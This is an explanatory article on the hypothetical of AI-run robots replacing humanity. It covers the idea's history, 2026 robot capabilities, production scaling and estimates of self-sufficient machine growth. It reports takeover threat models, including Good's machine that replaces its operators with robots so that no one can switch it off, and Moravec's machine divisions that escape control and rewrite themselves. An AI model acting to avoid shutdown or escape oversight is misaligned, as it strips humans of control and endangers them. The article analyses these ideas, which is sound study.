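# Robot and AI successors: could machines replace humanity, and would they have reason to?

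## What is the robot and AI successor scenario, and where did it come from?

The robot and AI successor scenario is a hypothetical future in which AI systems, running robots that can do every kind of physical work, replace humanity as the dominant actor on Earth. Machines would dig the ore, make the chips, run the power stations and build more machines without human help. The idea began in 1863, partly as a joke, later became a roboticist's forecast, and is now part of the debate about the risks of AI. People disagree about whether such machines could exist and keep themselves going, and about whether they would have a reason to get rid of humans. Evidence on one question does little to settle the other.

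### The scenario and its neighbours

The scenario centres on a *successor population*, a large number of AI-run machines that can maintain and copy themselves and that replace humanity as the dominant actor on Earth. Such a population is *self-sufficient*, meaning it can produce everything it needs, including more machines, chips and power, without human labour. A robot arm that welds cars is far from self-sufficient, because people mine its copper, make its processor and fix it when it jams.

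People often confuse this scenario with two others. In the first, merging, humans take on machine parts or move their minds into computers, so the successors are in some sense former people. In the second, a lone *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, outwits everybody, perhaps without ever having a body. A successor population need not include a superintelligence; enough machines as competent as an ordinary electrician or engineer might be enough. A lone superintelligence probably would need robots, because if it killed the people who run its power stations and had nothing to replace them, it would soon stop running.

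The scenario has two possible outcomes. *Elimination* is the death of all or nearly all humans, whether intended or a side effect. *Sidelining* means that humans stay alive but lose their influence over what happens to them and to the world. Either could follow from an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against the wishes of humans. Takeover stories usually involve a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users wanted it to have. But sidelining can also happen with everyone's consent, and some early versions of the scenario involve no misaligned machine.

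### From Butler to Good

On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. The watch, for example, was a shrunken descendant of the thirteenth-century clock. He argued that people were already building their successors as the dominant creatures on earth. He later developed these ideas in his novel *Erewhon*.

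Butler predicted that machines would sideline humans but treat them well. Humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably live better tame than wild. His reason was economic. Machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all make them, so they would look after people much as a farmer looks after livestock. But Butler saw that this would hold only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". He noted that people already used machines to make machines and had every incentive to go further. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, since one passage is about the courtship of steam engines. Even so, he had linked human safety to machines' dependence on people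 163 years ago.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot". Unlike Butler's gentle masters, its robots deliberately wipe out humanity. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early thinking about AI as a catastrophe, describes how they grow in power and intelligence and destroy the whole human race except for one survivor.

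Butler had left the reproduction of machines to "our feeble and imperfect imagination". In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to develop a theory of it. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that level, an automaton can build its equal or something better, and the process can become explosive. He was describing a threshold in principle, which leaves open how many mines and factories a real machine would need to support it.

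The statistician I. J. Good applied the same kind of argument to intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a capable enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that might lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He thought human survival depended on building one early, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on the condition that the machine be docile enough to help its makers keep control of it.

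Good's 1970 paper matters more for robots, though people cite it less. It addresses the suggestion that humans could always switch off the power. In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, the machine could recommend its own operators and ensure they were well paid, then later replace them with robots, leaving no human to switch it off. Good thus combined the idea of an intelligent machine with that of a robot workforce, and gave the machine a reason to have one. He also considered the complex society of machines that would follow if humans became "redundant and ultimately extinct", and thought it would be pointless if none of the machines were conscious.

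### Moravec's timetable

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this scenario into a forecast with dates. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that culture is increasingly stored outside human bodies. He argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can continue without human bodies. He called this moment a "genetic takeover" and welcomed it, regarding the machines as humanity's offspring. The view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity is now called *successionism*.

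The dates are based on an estimate of computing power. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared the nerve circuitry of the human retina with computer vision programs that do similar work. He estimated that the retina performs a billion computations per second and, scaling up, that the whole brain performs ten trillion. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold per decade, so he expected hardware to match a brain in less than fifty years. He then imagined four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that would load programs for different jobs as a personal computer does. Each generation lasts about ten years and has roughly thirty times the power of the one before.

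| Generation | Dates | Power (million instructions per second) | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finds its way around and handles everyday objects, under fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns on the job from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearses tasks in an internal simulation of the world; imitates others |
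| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasons about the simulation; turns general instructions into detailed plans |

The last power figure comes from Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). The 1993 text has 3,000,000, which is probably a slip, because the larger 1994 figure fits both the thirtyfold steps and his estimate for the brain.

The generations differ in how they handle a task in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot that cannot finish a step is stuck until somebody moves the furniture or changes the software. A second-generation robot finds a way round after some false starts. A third-generation robot practises in simulation first and likely succeeds at its first physical attempt. A fourth-generation robot can take an instruction as broad as "earn a living" or "make more robots" from its owner.

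In this scenario, humans lose their jobs first. Moravec saw that this would cause an economic problem because robots do not spend wages. If robots run the farms and factories while people make a living by amusing one another, money flows into industry and stops returning to consumers. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford. His remedy was to tax the robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. All of humanity would be comfortably retired by around 2050.

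In Moravec's scenario, retired humans would formally remain in charge, and robots would have no vote. Automated companies would have a body of law built into their software, an elaborate version of the rules against harming people that the novelist Isaac Asimov devised for his fictional robots. Law-abiding companies would band together against any rogue. When the science fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with machines that had broken the first. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* that Moravec conceded the arrangement was unstable and said everything would depend on how people built it.

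In Moravec's scenario, the built-in laws fail in space because nobody is there to maintain them, not because any machine rebels. Taxes and safety rules push the companies' research divisions out to the asteroids, where a small seed colony can grow from local rock and sunlight. Some parent companies then go bankrupt, leaving their divisions with no voters to control them. These divisions rewrite themselves as they please and compete for matter and energy, and those that fall behind become raw material for their neighbours. Moravec placed this around 2100 and later, and thought humans who stayed on Earth too long might routinely meet the same fate. He told Platt that humanity would not last long under these conditions, though the takeover would be "swift and painless".

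Two of the four periods have ended, and the third runs until 2030. Robots fell short of Moravec's forecast in both completed periods. In 2010 people could buy household robots that did one job, such as cleaning floors, but not general-purpose ones. By 2020 robots that learned new physical tasks for themselves were still mostly laboratory projects, although Moravec had thought they might be the largest industry on Earth by then. The obstacle was perceiving and handling objects, which he had himself identified as harder for machines than reasoning. Processor speed was sufficient, since desktop computers passed his first threshold around 2000.

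Moravec had been pushing his dates back for some time. In the 1970s he expected machines to equal humans by the mid-1980s. By 1995, according to Platt, he had moved his date for the first universal robots to around 2010, and he expected that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. That record is a good reason to distrust his timetable. It is a much weaker reason to doubt his argument about what would follow if the machines did arrive, which never depended on the decade.

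### Joy and the case for stopping

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) took Moravec's forecast seriously and was appalled by it. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was raising the alarm from inside the industry. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products could all copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He thought computing power might allow an intelligent robot by 2030, and that it was then only a "small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. That step is the weakest point in the essay, because a robot that can think as well as a person is still a long way from one that can make its own chips, and Joy offered no engineering argument for how robots would get there.

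He made a stronger case about how humans might be displaced. He quoted a passage from Moravec's 1999 book *Robot* that places the danger on Earth rather than among the asteroids. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive prices beyond human reach, and people would die out because they could not afford to live. He compared this to the way northern mammals displaced South American marsupials after the Panama land bridge rose. Moravec thought governments could delay this outcome by taxing the robots, "perhaps for a long while".

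Joy also quoted, with evident discomfort, a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber who killed three people in a campaign against technology. It describes how people could come to depend on machines without anyone seizing or surrendering power. They let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better, until the system is too complicated for anyone to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. In a second scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines, no longer needs everyone else, and may eliminate the rest of humanity.

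Joy's answer was that societies should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. His proposal is a narrower version of Butler's war on the machines, limited to what a treaty might contain.

### The claims the scenario needs

Stripped of its dates and asteroids, the scenario comes down to four claims.

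1. **Machines can do all physical and mental work.**
2. **They can sustain themselves.** This is self-sufficiency. How fast it could spread depends on the *robot doubling time*, the time in which the stock of robots and other AI-run machinery doubles.
3. **Their goals, or competition, give grounds to displace humans.** Hatred is not required. An *instrumental goal*, something sought because it helps with almost any further aim, such as resources or staying in operation, might be enough, and so might a market like Moravec's.
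4. **Nothing they want or need leads them to keep humans.** Humans might still be worth trading with, through *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Or the machines might have *slight concern*, a very small but positive weight on human welfare, where the fourth claim assumes *indifference*, which gives human survival no weight of its own, for or against.

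Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Machines might be able to do every job and still depend on chips from a few plants with human staff. A robot mining colony on an asteroid might copy itself without being able to do most jobs people do on Earth. Moravec's pensioners of 2050 live among machines that meet the first two claims but have no reason to displace anyone as long as their built-in laws hold. Machines with every reason to take over the land might still leave some of it to people because they care about them slightly.

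Machines could eliminate humanity and carry on afterwards only if all four claims hold, so that outcome can be no more probable than the least probable claim. Sidelining humanity requires less. In Butler's scenario, tame humans lose supremacy over the earth to machines that cannot yet reproduce without human help. Kaczynski's drift into dependence requires only that machines make decisions well enough for people to stop making their own.

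## How capable are AI-run robots in 2026, and how fast can they be built?

The scenario's first claim, that machines can do all physical and mental work, is not yet true of physical work. The best robots of 2026 often succeed more than nine times in ten at household jobs covered in their training, such as folding laundry, but they fail most attempts to seal a ziplock bag. Humanoid robots are also scarce. Factories make tens of thousands a year, while billions of people do physical work. Robots' abilities and numbers are both growing quickly, but people disagree about how long that can continue.

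### From an instruction to a movement

Most of the recent progress comes from *vision-language-action models*. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes them as models that turn camera images, language and the robot's state into physical actions in real time. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further to produce robot movements, so the robot doesn't have to learn from scratch what a mug is.

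Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, has published one such system in detail. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe what happens after somebody tells the robot to, say, clean the kitchen:

1. A planning model, which handles language and images, picks the next small step and writes it down in words, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also supply the step.
2. An image generator can then draw what the robot's cameras ought to show once the step is complete. It draws a fresh picture when the step changes or when four seconds have passed.
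3. The vision-language-action model takes in the words, the pictures, the views from up to four cameras (including the last few seconds) and the positions of the robot's joints.
4. A smaller network attached to it, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 movement commands.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then computes a new sequence. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so the model revises its movements two or three times a second.

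Moravec expected robots in the 2020s to rehearse tasks in an internal simulation. The pictures in the second step are a modest version of this.

Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced its system in July. A reasoning model watches the room, plans the steps, passes them to a vision-language-action model and tries again if one fails. It can do this for several minutes, over hundreds of decisions. The vision-language-action model can control a humanoid's whole body, including the legs, while earlier versions moved only the upper body. A smaller version adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists a November announcement of a faster Google robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

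Training relies heavily on *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and movements. The model learns to predict the person's movements. Ai and colleagues added first-person video of people doing chores, material from the web, and recordings of robots working on their own, including failures. A model that isn't told which attempts are good and which are bad tends to produce an average of them. The team therefore labelled recordings for speed, quality and mistakes, and when the robot runs, they always request top quality and no mistakes. With these labels, the model got better at folding laundry as the team added more recordings, including worse ones, whereas it could get worse without the labels.

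Simulation is the other main source of practice. The chip company NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.7, its model for humanoids, on large amounts of human and simulated data, according to *HWAM* (2026). Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning from teleoperators or in simulators.

### What the robots can and cannot do

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time. In one test, Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that had never folded laundry in its training data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who were also new to folding shirts with those arms. The model was therefore about as good as a skilled person controlling an unfamiliar machine, which is a much lower standard than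 a person using their own hands.

New jobs with several stages are harder. When the company asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% when a person talked it through the steps, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). Ai and colleagues then trained the planning model on the coaching, and the robot did roughly as well alone. It is less clear how new the task was. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a public dataset used in training includes a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. The developers concede that in a dataset this large they can hardly tell which tasks are unseen.

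Google DeepMind's own results are more uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the following figures from the company's charts.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hand | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
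| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with two-finger grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Gather assorted tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the system's finesse, but the system fails at this task nearly two times in three. The robots are also slow. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at the company, called true dexterity a distant goal and said robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes (The Next Web, *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

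Success rates fall further when outsiders do the testing. *Foresight* (2026) tested several models on real arms, with about 40 attempts each. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, arranged objects correctly 22% of the time, while SmolVLA did so 65% of the time. An earlier version of GR00T picked up three toys in 48% of attempts. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the success rate of the developers' own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training. Robots often had success rates near zero when plugging in a charger or driving a screw, though they usually got partway through the task.

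Some failures have little to do with physical skill. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 put an eggplant on a plate in four attempts out of five, but failed all five times when the instruction called for the ingredient of ratatouille instead of naming the eggplant. Across all tasks, it scored 95% on plain instructions and 0% on those that needed general knowledge or simple logic. The researchers' own system, which coordinates the robot's skills, scored 100% on both. The samples were small and the researchers were testing their own system, but the gap is too large to be luck.

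General-purpose AI is already closing gaps of this kind. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 100 simulated household tasks. The team found that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, could do some tasks that their trained robot model could not, so they gave it 14 of those tasks. Better language models can therefore make robots more capable without more robot data, at least in simulation.

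*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five generalist robot models on tasks that need physical common sense, and none exceeded a 30% success rate on any task. Success fell below 20% when something covered or hid the object, and to zero when the object was inside something else. Models with different designs failed in similar ways. The researchers suspect the cause is their shared training data, which rarely includes such situations. If so, better data might fix much of the problem.

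For a population of machines that has to look after itself, maintenance is the most important kind of work, and the one direct test of it went badly. *Fiatlux* (2026) tests whether a humanoid can climb a ladder and change a light bulb. The AI model GR00T N1.7, without training on the task, completed none of the twelve subtasks and did no better than a robot that received no commands. Human teleoperators couldn't get the robot up the ladder either, so the AI is only part of the problem.

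Outside tests also lag behind the technology. Many use π0.5 because anyone can download it, but its paper dates from April 2025. Google's new vision-language-action model is available only to early-access partners, and Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside robot builders in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The low scores therefore probably understate what the best current systems can do, though the developers' own scores come from tasks they chose themselves.

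### The argument about touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that today's approach to teaching humanoids dexterity leaves out touch, the sense that matters most. His companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms. A human hand, he noted, has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also described an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long, though she can still see and can feel the rest of her hand.

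Enthusiasts reply that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text once it had enough data, and will succeed with dexterity the same way. Brooks thinks they misread those successes, which depended on decades of earlier engineering. Engineers had found ways to record, compress and transmit sound and pictures so that a person elsewhere could still make sense of them, and this gave the learning systems usable input. Nobody has yet found a way to store or replay touch. On this view, a company that trains robots on videos of hands is collecting the wrong data, and more of it won't help. Brooks concluded that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, had said that useful humanoids were a few years away.

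Both men have a commercial interest. Huang's company sells the chips, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

Results from the year since then count partly against Brooks, because robots have learned to do more without touch than his argument suggested. He had endorsed a "humanoid robot Olympics", devised by his colleague Benjie Holson, of everyday tasks such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence has since run its own "Robot Olympics" experiments, and its π0.7 model can make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out about as well as models that specialise in each task. It uses two-finger grippers and relies on cameras and joint positions, with no touch sensors.

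Brooks's case has held up better on human-like hands. In Google DeepMind's tests, the five-fingered hand failed more than half the time at every task except unscrewing a bulb. Screwing one in requires lining up a thread that the hand partly hides from the camera, which people do mostly by feel. The low score on that task fits Brooks's argument, though it doesn't prove that the lack of touch caused the failures.

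His commercial prediction also still holds. Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026, when it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

A machine workforce might not need humanlike hands, because grippers and wheels might be enough in workplaces designed around them. Brooks expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid but that look like neither humans nor today's machines.

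### How fast factories could make them

Even if robots were fully capable, someone would still have to build them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates current robot output and how long it takes to double.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
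| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

These doubling times are for the yearly output of factories that people run. The doubling time of a self-sufficient robot population is a different measure, because it would also have to cover the population's mines and power stations.

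Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. In addition, most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or publicity, since the machines could do little useful work, and such demand is weak evidence of a future market for their labour. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers use them for inspection and security.

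The humanoid boom has continued in 2026. Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 in the same period of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Shipments are therefore still doubling roughly every six months. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone. The wide gap suggests that the sources define "humanoid" differently. All three figures exceed Epoch's estimate for the whole of 2025.

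It is less clear whether the new robots are doing useful work. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses make up over 70% of shipments, up from about half, but Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment and data collection only over the next five years. The forecasters expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and half a million by 2030, which would mean doubling about every 16 months.

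Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful that demand was practically unlimited. Companies would first build new factories. A Chinese company can build one in 6 to 9 months if cost doesn't matter, though 10 to 12 is usual, while Western companies typically need two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

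Parts are the other constraint. Factories already make enough cameras, batteries and bearings for far more robots. The scarce part is the precision gearbox, or reducer, which sits between a motor and a joint and trades speed for strength. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. A basic design needs six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other customers got any. The limit is the same for cycloidal gearboxes, with 2 million made a year and four needed in each robot. Dexterity is the skill robots most lack, and highly dexterous hands could triple the number of gearboxes in each robot, which would make them harder to mass-produce. But gearboxes are far easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged.

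If the surge came at the end of 2027, they judge that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. They also tried a cruder method, speeding up present growth by as much as wars have sped up the production of tanks, planes and drones, and got 10 to 30 million. The lower estimates are more convincing because they allow for the time it takes to build factories and expand the supply of gearboxes.

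Both estimates assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière don't model a superintelligence directing the work, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, though they expect these to shorten the timetable once many capable robots are in use. For the successor scenario, their figures therefore describe how fast the first few million robots might arrive, but are of little use for predicting growth after that.

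### What the makers predict

Robot makers, who have robots to sell, promise far more. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, has predicted about one billion humanoids by 2036, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*. He also estimates that 20 to 30 million could eventually match the output of the US economy. Even if manufacturers were making 10 million a year at the end of 2030, they would have to double their output every year for about six more years to reach a billion. American fighter plane production grew faster than that during the Second World War, but from a far smaller base. Musk's second estimate depends on robots working much better or faster than people, since the United States has well over 100 million workers.

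Brett Adcock, the chief executive of the humanoid robot company Figure, has said, "We're building a new species here" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock*). Unlike a biological species, though, Figure's robots don't reproduce, and people still make them.

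## Could machines maintain and copy themselves without human labour?

No machines can do this yet. Every AI system depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and would soon stop without them. Two detailed estimates suggest that if AI and robots could do all human work, an industrial system made only of machines could double in size every one to three years. Both estimates assume that ability, which is the hardest part to achieve.

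In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, proposed a test for self-sufficiency. A population of AI systems would pass if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots that existed at that moment. Passing depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people were still doing the maintenance when they died, there might be too few robots to keep the grid going.

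### What has to copy itself

A single robot probably couldn't build another robot on its own. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an array of factories to make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, with only the whole array able to copy itself.

Cotra describes some of what the array would have to do. To stay switched on, the machines would have to repair and eventually replace their power plants, data centres and robots. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. In the longer term, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

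### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar call the growth of such a system an "industrial explosion" and expect it to happen in three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive, and that better-run companies would triple output on top of that. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by twelve, which they round down to about ten. That is probably too high. The gains overlap, since well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers, and ten times the output would also need far more ore, power and machinery.

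In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in roughly a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling. They expect growth to speed up because production costs usually fall as an industry produces more. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

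The third stage consists of very small machines, which could copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so they suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But fruit flies live on food that other organisms have made, and they don't need mines or chip factories. The comparison shows that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but not that it could rebuild an industrial economy. Machines wouldn't have to reach this stage to be self-sufficient, because they would already have stopped needing people in the second.

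### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Davidson and Hadshar base their one-year figure on two rough methods. They start the first by imagining that humanoid robots as capable as people appear tomorrow, at about the price of today's robots.

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, or three times as many hours, and with expert direction it might get twice as much done per hour. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months (100,000 ÷ 240,000 = 0.42 years). If the robots' owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double about every five months.

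*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot earning $250,000 a year would pay for itself in six months. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates six weeks. Both assume about the same earnings, and the estimates differ almost entirely because Binder assumes a lower price of $30,000 per robot.

All these calculations leave out most of the cost of new factories. If a factory lasts ten years, each year's robots normally account for a tenth of its cost. But if the robot population is to double in one year, the factories must double too, so that year's robots must account for the full cost of a new factory, ten times the usual share. If the population doubles in two years, the share is five times the usual one.

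Suppose, for illustration, that $30,000 of the robot's $100,000 price goes towards the factory. Doubling in one year would then cost $70,000 + 10 × $30,000 = $370,000 per robot, but each robot would earn $240,000 in that time. Doubling in two years would cost $70,000 + 5 × $30,000 = $220,000, and each robot would earn $480,000. Earnings would equal costs at a doubling time of about 15 months, three times the original estimate.

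Building faster also costs more. A factory usually takes one or two years to build, but the robots would have to build factories in weeks to double their numbers every five months. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year, because today's robot prices include the pay of engineers and managers whom AI would replace.

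Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in the second method, which estimates how long industrial equipment takes to produce its own value in new equipment. They cite US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures showing that American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machinery. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about two years. (Forethought's page has billions instead of trillions, which must be a slip. Binder's total from the same bureau's data is about $27 trillion for all private plant and equipment, and manufacturing can't be only 0.02% of that.) They then suppose that skilled AI management could make production two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

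That last step is a guess, and without it the method gives two years. But new equipment can start producing more equipment before the two years are up, and this compounding would bring the doubling time nearer to 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar give "about one year" in one place and "a few years" in another. The longer figure is safer, since even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which were in great demand, took about two years to double.

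### Counting what every industry needs

Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a more thorough method based on *input-output tables*. These are government records of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s. John von Neumann, who also worked on the theory of self-copying automata, later showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could grow.

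A small economy with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. It has 100 identical machines and two industries. Each machine in the steel industry makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in the machine industry uses 10 tonnes a year to build one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

1. Put 50 machines in each industry. The steel industry makes 500 tonnes, exactly enough for the machine industry to build 50 machines.
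2. Ten of these replace worn-out machines and 40 are extra. The economy grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years.
3. No other split is faster. With 60 machines making steel, only 40 are left to build machines. With 40 making steel, there is only enough steel for 40 new machines.
4. If people take half of the 40 extra machines for their own use, growth falls to 20% a year and doubling takes nearly four years.

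If 80 of the 100 machines make consumer goods, ten make steel, and ten build machines, the economy builds only ten machines a year. That is just enough to replace those that wear out, so the economy doesn't grow. Today's economy is closer to this case. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Many more factories would be useless because nobody would be available to work in them. Robots would remove that limit. If every machine needed a robot operator that took a tenth as much steel and work to build as the machine, growth in the earlier case would fall only from 40% to about 35%.

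Binder does the same calculation for about 400 American industries. In symbols, he looks for the mix of industries *x* that satisfies

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

where *Ax* is the materials and services that the industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment they need to grow at rate *g*. Only one mix balances the equation with every industry producing something, and its *g* is the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

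A fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested half of it. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the doubling time changes as he adds more costs. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times in years, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Plants run as they do today | Plants run round the clock, with stops for maintenance |
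|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Goods for people to consume | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A doubling time of one year is therefore at the fast end of Binder's results, and including every cost makes it two to three years. The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Tables for other developed countries give an average of 1.3 years with free labour, and Germany is the slowest at 1.8. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that doubling could take four to eight months if factories changed their methods to suit machine workers.

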